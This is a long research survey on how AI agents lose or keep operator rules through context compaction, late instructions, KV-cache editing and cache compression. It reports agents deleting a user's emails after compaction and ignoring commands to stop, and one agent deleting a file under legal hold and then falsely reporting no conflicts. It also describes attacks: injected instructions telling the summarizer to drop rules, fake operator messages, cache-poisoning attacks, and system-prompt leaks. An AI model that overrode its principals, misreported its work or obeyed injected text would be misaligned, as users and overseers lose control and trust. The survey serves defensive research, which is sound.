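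Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop. The loss of an early instruction can't explain why it ignored those commands. Yue had tried to delete other instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and she thought she might have missed one.

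In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They ran 100 sessions, compacted each one when it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue" that authorized no deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

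The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional emails, which may explain why repeating the instruction didn't always work.

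Wang and colleagues then tested a wider range of instructions, such as showing a draft before sending it. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. The results varied greatly with the type of session and the model writing the summary. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the setting. Many of the test histories were unrelated conversations joined together, which could make an early instruction look less important than it would in a real session. But no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions that people had written in real software projects.

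Rules that exist only in the conversation are most at risk. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full history was in view, but after one compaction they broke the rules in 30% of runs. For a subset of models and rules, Chen also varied where the rule appeared. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message and by 33 when it was in a tool's output.

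Chen also edited one model's summaries. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back, so the missing text caused the violations. However, the summaries in these experiments were very short. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%.

Violations of company-specific rules, such as spending limits and approved regions, rose by 50 points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing private data, rose by only 6. Models have learned the general norms in training, but a company-specific rule, such as a ban on two versions of axios, appears only in the prompt.

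Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In Chen's tests, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested instruction files from 20 real projects, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code's compaction prompt. 53% of the safety rules remained after one round and 10% after five. These figures overstate the danger for a main CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reloads from disk instead of summarizing. They are more relevant to rules that a user typed during the session.

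An attacker can also try to make the summary omit a rule. Chen planted a document in the agent's history and tested five company rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 40% of runs when the document was merely long, and in 65% when it also included an instruction for the summarizer to drop policy notes to save space.

### Keeping a rule through compaction

The simplest remedy, which Chen calls pinning, is to keep the rules outside the summary and add them back unchanged after each compaction. Pinning reduced violations to zero in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. However, a fake operator message that claimed to cancel the rule still succeeded in 17% of runs.

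Operators can pin rules easily because they already know which ones to keep. Rules that users mention in passing are harder to pin because something has to find them first. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to extract them, and more than 90% survived compaction.

The wording of a warning affects whether such a system recognises it. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asked GPT-5.4-mini to identify them. It recognised all the commands but only 62% of the plain statements of fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Anthropic advises that late system messages state what has changed, which favours such statements. A warning should therefore contain both the fact and the rule, for example "axios 1.14.1 contains malware, so do not install it."

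In Claude Code, a user can type an urgent rule into the running session and add it to the main CLAUDE.md at the same time. The message supplies the rule until compaction, and the file restores it afterwards.

### How long an old rule can last

An old CLAUDE.md stays in use until someone restarts, clears or manually compacts the session, or until the history grows long enough to trigger automatic compaction. At the median sizes in *TraceLab*, each request adds 1,089 tokens to the history, including the model's output. Wang and colleagues' coding sessions grew at a similar rate, about 900 tokens per request if each request accounts for two of their turns.

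The compaction threshold varies by product. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts by default when the context window is 90% full. Recent Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens, and Claude Code users can set a lower threshold. The table assumes that the rule changes when the session has 20,000 tokens and that each request adds 1,089.

| Compaction threshold | Requests under the old rule | Time at 5 seconds per request | Time at 1 minute per request |
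|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 tokens (90% of a 200,000-token window) | about 150 | 12 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 500,000 tokens | about 440 | 37 minutes | 7 hours |
| 900,000 tokens (90% of a million-token window) | about 810 | 67 minutes | 13.5 hours |

Five seconds is close to the median in *TraceLab*. An agent that runs long test suites would be closer to the last column. Waiting for people adds much more time. If the agent works for only 8% of the session, as in *TraceLab*, a session with 67 minutes of work lasts about 14 hours.

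Only about one in ten *TraceLab* sessions had 135 or more requests triggered by tool results. Most sessions would therefore end before automatic compaction, and the old file would apply throughout.

Claude Code can also compact a long conversation while the session is idle, if the session uses the one-hour cache. *Claude Code Memory*, a set of notes on the product, reports that this happens after about 54 minutes in sessions above 200,000 tokens. A shorter session could stay open all weekend with its old rules, although they would do no harm until the agent resumed work.

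A lower threshold would load an edited CLAUDE.md sooner, but the summarizer would also run more often and be more likely to drop rules that exist only in the conversation. In Managed Agents, changing the threshold would not update the system prompt, because the prompt is fixed for the whole session. The operator has to append a correction or start a new session.

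## Do models obey a rule that arrives late?

Appending a rule to a long session costs a few cents, which are wasted if the model doesn't follow the rule. There are two plausible guesses about whether it will.

A late rule may have an advantage because instructions tend to lose influence as a conversation grows. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering language models, attributes this loss to declining attention to the earlier text. A ban on axios appended at request 60 sits right before the model's next output, while the system prompt may be more than 100,000 tokens away.

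The second guess is that the session's history makes the model less likely to follow the rule. By request 60, the session may contain a dozen successful package installations and only one sentence forbidding any more. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, including those in their own earlier actions.

### A goal reversed after 15 steps

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to an operator changing a rule mid-session. Models managed a simulated stock portfolio under a system prompt that told them to maximize profit. After 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make minimizing carbon emissions the goal, then ran 10 more steps. Throughout the simulation, news and messages from fictional stakeholders pushed against the current goal.

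The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models reliably switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Sonnet was much better at switching when it could reason before acting. The models almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

In this experiment, Menon and colleagues edited the start of the prompt instead of appending a message. The model then received a system prompt that seemed to have demanded low emissions all along, followed by 15 steps in which it had apparently ignored that demand. An appended message would have marked when the goal changed. Appending a rule takes less compute than editing the system prompt and may also work better, but they didn't compare the two.

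In another of their experiments, the system prompt announced in advance that the goal would change partway through. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, ran the simulation until ten steps after the change, then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong stocks they already held. A coding agent could make the same mistake by refusing to install axios 1.14.1 while leaving an installed copy in place.

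In an earlier study, *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) used a similar simulation with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The longer an agent had pursued a temporary first goal, the worse it did at returning to its main one. They found evidence that the agents became more prone to copying patterns as the context grew, which supports the second guess.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a later message with less authority overrides an earlier one. They put the profit goal in the system prompt, then immediately sent a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually followed the user. The user's next message might therefore displace an operator's late rule even if the model had accepted it.

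### One correct decision can lead to a wrong one

A model's earlier actions can pull it towards breaking a rule even when those actions were correct. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model worked through a queue of ten items, such as old files to delete. The seventh file was under an active legal hold, so deleting it was a violation. In half the queues, the third file had been under a legal hold that someone had since lifted, so deleting it was correct. In the other half, the third file was ordinary.

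All 13 models broke the restriction more often after the lifted hold than after an ordinary file. Nemotron-3.5, the most affected, avoided a violation in 94.5% of runs after the ordinary file but in only 47.1% after the lifted hold. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 99.5% to 76.6%. The effect was tiny in some models, including Qwen3.8-27B, whose rate fell from 100% to 98.9%.

To find the cause, the researchers edited the history so that the model appeared to have skipped the third file. The model then became more likely to skip the seventh. The same edit to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. This suggests the models copied their decision from one legal-hold file to the next without properly checking whether the second hold was still active.

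The main tests ran with reasoning off, and no rule changed partway through. The models also had to infer the restriction from each item's record, because their instructions didn't state it. But the effect also appeared in a customer-service test with reasoning on and an explicit rule against reactivating certain phone lines. All four models tested there broke the rule more often just after correctly reactivating a similar line.

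In a coding session, the equivalent of the lifted hold would be an earlier, safe version of axios. An agent that has just correctly installed a safe version may be more likely to install 1.14.1, because the two commands look almost the same.

### When users change their minds

Users revise their requests far more often than operators revise their rules, and researchers have studied users' revisions in more detail. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that turns tasks with checkable answers into conversations. A simulated user reveals a task bit by bit, replaces some details and withdraws others, then asks for the final answer without summarizing what still applies.

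On 627 tasks, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as outdated details rose from about 1.6 to 4.7 per conversation. The researchers then tested eight models on 125 tasks. The models fully solved 58–64% of them when given the final version in a single message, but only 18–26% in the hardest conversations.

The harder conversations were also longer, so the researchers checked whether length alone caused the drop. They stated the whole task at the start and then added messages confirming that nothing had changed. The mean score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message and far above the 0.469 for conversations of the same length with revisions, so length explains little of the drop. However, the model in this control also didn't have to assemble the task from pieces, so the revisions may not account for the whole difference.

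Some failures did not come from obeying an old instruction. Agents often correctly dropped withdrawn requirements, and a common error on tool-calling tasks was putting a new value in the wrong field. Scores on those tasks rose slightly as the conversations got harder, from 0.657 to 0.705. That's somewhat reassuring for agent sessions, which consist mostly of tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues also built StateForge, in which a second model keeps a list of the requirements that still apply. The harness inserts this list after the cached history and before the user's latest message, so the cache stays valid. The list raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single message. The old history therefore lowered the score even when the model had the correct requirements.

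StateForge did not clearly outperform ordinary recaps with the same computing budget. Much of the benefit may come from restating the current requirements near the end.

### Corrections in the middle of reasoning

With today's hosted models, a new rule must wait for the next request. An operator who runs an open-weight model could instead pause it while it is reasoning, insert the rule and let it continue. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with corrections to maths and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late in the reasoning.

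Models often treated the correction as suspect. In one example, the original problem allowed scores from 0 upward and the correction changed the minimum to 1. The model's reasoning kept returning to the original wording and to which version was right. When the correction arrived 30% of the way through the reasoning, this pattern accounted for roughly 80% of the resulting errors. It occurred even though the system prompt included an instruction to expect updates. It was rare in one model, GPT-OSS.

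Adding a short statement in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, eliminated the problem on the easier maths tests but helped less on competition maths and programming. However, anyone can write such a statement, including an attacker.

### The trade-off with prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. An emergency warning from the operator can look very similar, because both arrive unexpectedly in the middle of a task, often next to a tool result, and tell the agent to depart from its earlier instructions. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for refusing malicious instructions in simulated web content, even when they appear authoritative or urgent, and a genuine warning about axios is also authoritative and urgent.

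A model that is too suspicious could ignore the warning and install the malware, while one that is too trusting could let a web page rewrite its rules. Training that reduces one kind of error can increase the other, unless the model gets better at telling the two sources apart.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message placed right after a tool result. The message has the correct role and comes from the operator, but these models can mistake it for an attack because of its position. The models in Chen's compaction tests sometimes made the opposite mistake and accepted a fake operator message that claimed to cancel a rule.

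Anthropic advises stating what has changed instead of overriding the user because of a similar trade-off. Claude's resistance to instructions that seem to work against the user protects people from a hostile operator or a compromised harness, but it can also make Claude less likely to follow a legitimate instruction.

### Which studies tested operator rules?

| Study | What changed or arrived late | Whose instruction was it? |
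|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Details of the task | The user's |
| Wu and colleagues | A correction during reasoning | The user's |
| Menon and colleagues, goal reversal | The goal in the system prompt | The operator's |
| Tian and colleagues | No rule changed; a restricted item followed a similar permitted one | Standing restrictions on the items |
| Santos-Grueiro | A notice that an approval or its conditions had changed | The operator's, with the rule in place from the start |

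The most encouraging results come from Santos-Grueiro's permission tests, in which a notice stopped nearly all unauthorized changes by the Claude and GPT models. But these agents had been told from the start that the change required a valid approval. The notice supplied a new fact that triggered this existing rule, and following an existing rule is probably easier than following a new one that contradicts it.

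An operator choosing between an edit and an appended message needs a more direct comparison, which none of these studies made. It would take one saved session in which an agent had been working under an old rule, then test the same new rule in four versions:

- in the system prompt from the beginning, with a history that complies with it
- in a system prompt edited at request 60
- in a system message appended at request 60
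- in a user message appended at request 60

Repeating this at different session lengths would show whether a longer history under the old rule makes models less likely to follow the new one. At 200,000 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, the input for 100 runs of the next step would cost about $5 per version, because runs of the same version could share a cache. Providers could easily afford to run this test on each new model and publish the results.

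### Wording, repetition and checking

Besides the fact and the rule, a warning should state what to do about work already done, as the rollback instruction in the axios warning does. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the whole budget counted, including stocks it already held. Most other models improved little or not at all.

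Simple rules are also easier to follow. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models written policies for answering questions about images. As the policy grew from two levels of conditions to six, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 72% to 13%. The policies were in the prompt from the start, so models could do worse when a rule with many exceptions arrives late.

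Labelling individual items can help more than repeating a general rule. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's current status beside it, the effect of the earlier decision fell by at least 87%. A harness could similarly add "blocked version" wherever axios 1.14.1 appears in new tool results. But if the harness can reliably identify the bad version, it can also block the installation. Labels are more useful when the agent has to use judgment, such as when deciding how to repair a project that depends on the package.

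Repeating an instruction helps when its effect fades over a conversation. In *DIAL*, an instruction to work a certain concept into the answers scored 0.25 at the tenth turn when given once and 1.34 when repeated in every user message. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model began exceeding its word limit on the second turn and complied again after a reminder on the fourth.

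*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD and gradually stopped showing the assigned symptoms. Repeating the full description reduced this drift by 35–38%, while a two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22–27%. The best method, which used a separate model to identify which behaviours had drifted and write a specific correction, reduced it by 87%.

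Sending reminders only when the monitor detected drift was no better than sending them on a fixed schedule, so an operator can start with a fixed schedule. In the cost section's 200-request session on Opus 5.5, repeating a 300-token rule every ten requests would add about 15 cents. The percentages may not apply to bans, though, because playing a character is quite different from obeying a ban.

An agent's compliance needs checking even when a rule has been in the system prompt from the start. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested customer-service agents that had an airline's full policy from the beginning. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on only 46% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%. They added a second model that checked each proposed change to a booking against the policy and the conversation. If a step was missing, the second model blocked the change and returned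 instructions for the next step. With this check, the success rates rose to 58% and 78%, and neither agent failed any of the tasks that required a refusal.

The checker needs more of the conversation for some rules than for others. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from the checker, none of the 104 runs that required a legitimate booking change succeeded, because it couldn't tell whether the customer had agreed. At 200,000 tokens on Opus 5.5, the first check that reads the whole history would cost about $1, as much as editing the agent's system prompt. Later checks could reuse the checker's own cache.

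For the axios ban, the checker needs only the rule and the proposed command, so each check would cost a fraction of a cent. The short prompt also leaves out earlier decisions that might mislead the checker. Tian and colleagues found that when a model judged an item in a fresh context, its earlier decisions no longer had an effect in six of the seven models they tested, although the agents then asked the user for help more often. If code can fully express the rule, a second model isn't needed. In *Concordat* (2026), two models sometimes broke a rule requiring the customer's confirmation when the rule was only in the system prompt, but never when code enforced it.

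An agent's own report is poor evidence that it obeyed. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, an agent deleted a file still under a legal hold, then reported no legal-hold conflicts. After sending the axios warning, the harness should inspect the project's installed packages instead of asking the agent whether it complied.

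## Can the cache be edited in place, and does the old rule then lose its influence?

If an operator appends a new rule, the old one stays in the history, and the model may still follow it. Rewriting the old rule removes its text but makes the server reprocess everything after it. Some researchers have tried to avoid both problems by editing the cache in place. The server changes the stored keys and values for one passage and keeps most or all of the later ones.

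The model computed the cached values for later tokens while attending to the old rule, so the agent might still act on the rule even after an operator removes it from both the prompt and the cache.

### Leyline's two modes

Leyline, which Ma and colleagues proposed in June 2026, takes a directive with four parts: the first token to replace, the token at which to stop, the replacement text and a mode. For a four-token rule near the start of a session, the directive might be

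(500, 504, "You cannot install packages", AMORTIZE)

AMORTIZE is the default mode. The server keeps the cache before token 500 and processes the replacement text. If the replacement has a different length, the server also rotates the later keys to their new positions. For a move of Δ positions,

new key = R(Δ) × old key

where R(Δ) is the rotation that stands for a move of Δ positions. This works because rotating a key for position i by a further Δ gives the same position code as computing it for position i + Δ. The server changes nothing else in the later text.

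Ma and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a prompt that contained the calculation 25+9=34 and then asked for the answer. They replaced the 57-token passage containing the calculation with an 11-token note saying that text had been truncated. The model answered 0 when it processed the shortened prompt from scratch, but 34 after Leyline edited the cache, because the stored values for the few tokens after the passage still reflected the calculation.

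Leyline was also tested on random edits to prompts for a model called Moonlight. In 30 trials, the original and edited prompts led to different outputs when processed from scratch. Leyline's output matched the original prompt's output in 25 of these trials and never matched the edited prompt's.

This is the intended behaviour. If an agent drops an old test log to save space, it helps to keep what the model has already worked out from the log. For a revoked rule, it is exactly what the operator doesn't want. Suppose the rule changes from "You may install packages" to "You cannot install packages":

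| Text after the edit | Stored values after AMORTIZE | Stored values after FORGET |
|---|---|---|
| You cannot install packages | New | New |
| Please update the project | Computed under "may" | Computed under "cannot" |
| I'll install axios next | Computed under "may" | Computed under "cannot" |

In FORGET mode, the server reprocesses everything after the edit, as it would after an ordinary system prompt change. Ma and colleagues recommend this mode for removing sensitive content and correcting errors that would otherwise keep misleading the agent. A revoked rule must also stop influencing the agent, so only FORGET is suitable for revoking one. Even then, the history still contains the agent's plan to install axios, and the operator may need to append a message explaining the change.

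Leyline's speed gains all come from AMORTIZE. With prompts of about 17,000 tokens, it raised the cache hit rate by 11.2 percentage points over ordinary prefix caching and cut response times by up to 241 milliseconds, or 4.4%. On recordings of two real agent sessions, it was 5.3% faster in one and 0.6% slower in the other. FORGET takes as long as an ordinary edit.

### Where the old rule's influence is stored

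Li investigated why in-place edits fail. In the main test, the prompt contained an order's status and a rule that an agent may cancel the order only if the status is pending. Changing the status from pending to shipped should make the agent refuse to cancel. When Li replaced only the keys and values for the status, Llama-3.1-8B still decided as if the order were pending. When Li also recomputed everything after the status, the decision changed completely.

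The model had made its decision while processing the prompt and stored it in the keys and values of later tokens, particularly punctuation and line breaks. Replacing the stored values of the eight most influential later tokens produced 74–79% of the full change in the decision, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random later tokens.

In another test, Li changed one word of the rule and left the status alone, which is closer to what an operator would do. Replacing the stored values for that word produced less than 1% of the full change in the decision, while replacing those for the later text produced almost all of it.

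When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before answering, it reread the edited status and reached the right decision, but the same edit had no effect when it answered directly. Agents often reason before they act, so an in-place edit may work better for them than it did in the direct-answer tests. However, the benefit of reasoning varied between models, and the test prompts were much simpler than a session containing plans and tool results from 60 requests handled under the old rule.

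Appending a line that stated the new status was enough, whether or not the model reasoned. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the correct decision from about 1.0 to 0.81. This fits Anthropic's advice on wording late messages.

### Recomputing part of the history

A server can also recompute values for only the later tokens that seem to matter most, rather than keeping or recomputing all of them. *KV Packet* (2026) describes how two earlier methods choose these tokens. CacheBlend recomputes the tokens whose stored values differ most from freshly computed ones, typically about 15% of the text. EPIC recomputes tokens at the start of each separately cached passage, where attention tends to concentrate.

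Recomputing these tokens supplies the information missing from separately cached passages, like the ones about Messi's and Ronaldo's goals. *CacheWeave* (2026) notes that this can also use more memory, since each session may need its own copy of blocks it would otherwise share.

After a rule change, the later text has to lose information instead of gaining it. Li found that a CacheBlend-style method did poorly in the order test. The method chose the tokens whose keys had changed most, which weren't the ones that held the old decision.

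PatchKV, from September 2026, is a closer fit because Yang and colleagues designed it for edits in the middle of an agent's history. It recomputes the stored values for a stretch of text just after the edit, where they change most, and predicts the length of that stretch from the lengths of the prompt's parts. It also recomputes the 1.5% of more distant tokens that received the most attention before the edit. In one test, it recomputed about 9% of the tokens in total.

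The distant tokens were important. When the researchers repaired only the nearby stretch, three models continued exactly as they would have after a full recomputation in 81–87% of cases. Also repairing the distant tokens that received high attention raised this to 95–97%.

PatchKV produced its first token 2.5 to 3.9 times as fast as full recomputation. Yang and colleagues measured quality on nine combinations of models and question-answering tasks, using F1, a score out of 100 for how well an answer matches the correct one. PatchKV matched or beat full recomputation in six combinations and scored at most 0.67 points lower in two others. CacheBlend tied with PatchKV in three combinations and beat it by up to 1.36 points in three others, but was slower in all nine.

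PatchKV outperformed full recomputation in some cases, but the likely reason makes it risky for editing rules. Some edits replaced a passage with a shorter summary, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the values PatchKV kept still held evidence that the summary had left out. Retaining that information helps a model answer questions, but it could also lead the model to keep following a rule after it has been revoked.

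In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a safety use. They inserted a malicious skill file, a set of instructions that made Qwen3-8B choose the wrong tool, and then tried to erase its influence after the model had processed it. A trained adapter generates replacement keys and values for the erased passage. These are meant to counteract the passage's effect on later text, so the server can leave that text's cache entries unchanged.

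On a simple retrieval test with up to 32,000 tokens, KVEraser almost matched full recomputation. It was worse than full recomputation at undoing the malicious instructions, but about 11 times as fast. Other methods did worse still, including deleting the passage's stored values, telling the model to ignore the passage, and recomputing 15% of the later text. KVEraser also needs someone to identify the bad passage first, and the tests covered only one passage at a time.

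An attacker can make leftover influence much harder to remove. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that places optimized text in front of an ordinary document and lets the server cache both. When another user submitted only the document, the server reused its stored values, and the attacker's text influenced the answer without appearing in the prompt. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on average and remained effective when the server recomputed half the tokens. An old operator rule isn't optimized to survive like this, but the attack shows that recomputing a fixed share of the text doesn't guarantee that earlier text loses its influence.

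| Method | What it recomputes after the edit | Result compared with full recomputation | Tests with instructions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leyline, AMORTIZE | Nothing; it corrects positions | Keeps the old text's influence by design | None on revoked rules | Prototype built on SGLang |
| Leyline, FORGET | Everything | The same | None needed beyond those for an ordinary edit | Standard server behaviour |
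| CacheBlend | About 15% of tokens | Similar to PatchKV in most question-answering tests | A similar method did poorly on Li's order rule | Deployed through LMCache |
| EPIC | The first few tokens of each passage | No direct comparison for changed rules | A related method fell short on malicious skill files | Research method |
| PatchKV | About 9% of tokens in one test | Within 0.67 F1 points, or better, in eight of nine tests | None | Prototype |
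| KVEraser | Nothing; it replaces the erased passage | Nearly equal on simple retrieval, worse on harder tasks | Malicious skill files | Prototype with public code |

None of these studies tested revoking an operator's rule partway through a long agent session. Ma and colleagues list no feature from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for editing the cache in place. Anthropic can clear old tool results from a conversation, but its server then reprocesses the text that follows.

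LMCache, which stores and moves caches for vLLM and SGLang, needs particular attention. If an operator has turned on CacheBlend-style reuse and then edits the system prompt, the server could match later passages by their text alone and reuse values it computed under the old rule. An ordinary edit would then have an effect close to that of AMORTIZE. Operators who use this feature should exclude the agent's history from it, or at least turn it off for the first request after a policy change.

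Editing the cache in place has little benefit when adding a rule. If PatchKV recomputed 9% of a 119,000-token history, it would process about 10,700 tokens, while appending a 300-token rule requires processing only 300. Editing is more useful when text must be removed, such as a password or a malicious instruction. But leftover influence is also most dangerous in those cases, so full recomputation is worth the extra compute.

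*Contexture* (2026) describes a way to reduce this recomputation without approximating. The method removes old text from agents' histories and lets the server recompute what follows, but takes into account how much cached text would be lost. If nothing after the removed text is still in the cache, it makes the change immediately. This suits routine cleanup better than an urgent revocation, as does waiting for the cache to expire.

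### A deleted message that still chose the recipient

An old cache can also influence an agent when nobody has tried to edit it. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, August 2026) studied what happens when an application cancels part of a session but continues from the same cache.

Their agent had to send a confidential summary of revenue and customer data to "finance-desk", the recipient named in its policy. Before sending it, the agent explored a possible next step and read text that named a different recipient, "red-canary", which stood for an attacker. The application rejected this step and deleted it from the transcript, but to save time it kept the KV cache, which still held entries for the deleted text. It then asked the agent to choose a recipient and send the summary.

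To show that the cache alone was responsible, Zhang and Yang ran the final request twice with the same new tokens, which did not include the attacker's name. One run continued from the old cache and the other from a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

The experiment covered seven families of open-weight models. The attacker's text arrived as a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message, and its wording ranged from a neutral statement to a command. This gave nine cases per model and 63 in total. The agent sent the data to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with a rebuilt cache.

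The table also shows what happened when the system prompt told the agent to ignore anything from a rejected step.

| Model | Old cache | Old cache, with the warning | Rebuilt cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
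| Phi-4 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The warning was unreliable because nothing in the cache marked the text as rejected. The attack changed the decision in 10 of 21 cases when the text gave a direct order, and in 7 of 21 when it only stated a recipient.

In all 63 cases, the old cache led to the same outcome as leaving the attacker's text in the prompt, so deleting the text from the transcript made no difference. The three models that never chose the attacker had the same old cache as the others, so their resistance came from how they responded to the text and might not hold for a different message.

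Zhang and Yang tested whether the old cache's greater length alone had confused the models. They replaced only the attacker's name in the rejected text with the same number of neutral tokens, and all 25 harmful decisions disappeared.

The failure also occurred without unusual code, both with the standard way of continuing a conversation in Hugging Face's Transformers library and with LangGraph, a toolkit whose "time travel" feature returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint. LangGraph restored the transcript correctly every time, but the separately stored cache still led to the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases, an error that a developer could not have found by checking the transcript.

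These results apply to software that continues from a retained session handle without checking the cache against the current transcript. Exact-match prefix caches, such as those in vLLM and SGLang, don't have this problem. Zhang and Yang list the internal caches of commercial providers as unknown and don't estimate how many real applications keep a handle after cancelling a step.

The repair is straightforward here because the rejected text is at the end of the session. The application can cut the cache back to the last approved token, restore a saved copy from that point, or rebuild the cache from the transcript. Each method prevented every harmful decision in the tests. Only the affected session needs the repair. In an estimate for a server with 64 customers, repairing one session added 101 milliseconds, while clearing everyone's cache added about 6.5 seconds in total.

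A revoked rule near the start is harder to remove, because cutting the cache back to that point discards all the later history. An operator whose software uses retained handles should still rebuild the cache after changing such a rule. They can also use the researchers' method to test whether the old rule still has influence, by running the next request from both the retained cache and a fresh one and comparing the actions the agent chooses.

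### When the server drops a rule to save memory

Memory-saving methods can cause the reverse problem, in which a rule that should still apply disappears from the cache while its text remains in the prompt.

Some methods drop individual tokens from the cache of a running session, and the model continues without them. Ordinary eviction of whole cache blocks doesn't have this effect, because the server recomputes or reloads the blocks when the agent's next request arrives.

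StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones in the cache. H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention overall, while SnapKV prioritises tokens that the end of the prompt attends to. None of these methods checks whether a token belongs to a safety rule.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five such methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They gave each model a system prompt containing a rule against revealing its instructions, followed by an ordinary task instruction. They then compressed the cache for the system prompt and either gave the model its task or asked it to reveal the instructions.

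The models generally kept doing the task well even at high compression, but they soon began revealing their instructions. Most of the methods had kept more of the task instruction than of the rule, and this imbalance was especially large with StreamingLLM and SnapKV. At very high compression the leaks declined, but only because the models had lost the text they would have revealed.

When the rule came last, the models instead followed the task instruction less well. An operator who tested only ordinary tasks would probably have missed the loss of the rule in the original order, and the harness's log wouldn't have shown it because every request still contained the full system prompt.

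Chen and colleagues tested two remedies. One marks important words that the server must never drop, and the other makes the server drop a similar share of each instruction. Both reduced leaks with little harm to task performance. Marking a rule is the better choice when the operator knows in advance which rules matter.

Keeping the right tokens may not be enough in a long session. Chatterjee tested coding sessions of 100,000 tokens with a cache that could hold only 2,048. One method kept 99.6% of the tokens that later steps needed, but the model had trouble using the distant ones. Accuracy fell from 93% to 64% as the distance between a definition and its use grew from 2,000 to 90,000 tokens.

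Chatterjee's PACE renumbers the tokens it keeps so that all are within about 8,000 positions of the model's next output. This raised accuracy to 97–100% at every distance. On a new set of tasks, PACE passed 97% of hidden tests, compared with 42% for H2O and 3% for SnapKV.

PACE decides what to keep partly from the agent's plan, which lists the earlier text that each future step will need. Text that isn't listed gets no special protection. A planner would naturally list a data structure that step 12 uses, but could easily omit a ban on axios, because no step depends on it. A harness that uses PACE should mark every standing rule as necessary for all future steps. Chatterjee tested coding specifications, not safety rules, so marked safety rules would still need a separate test.

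Servers can also save memory by storing each cached number with fewer bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) calls this standard practice and examines how it affects models' refusals of harmful requests. Across eleven models, the point at which refusals began to break down ranged from 6 bits per number for Qwen to 2 bits for Gemma. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't reveal the problem. The paper studied refusals learned in training, but it would be sensible to test operators' rules at the same precision too.

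Standard tests may make token-dropping look safer than it is. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) notes that most common tests of long-range recall give the compression method the question before it drops any tokens. In a real session, the server has to drop tokens without the later question, for example 50 requests before the agent considers installing axios.

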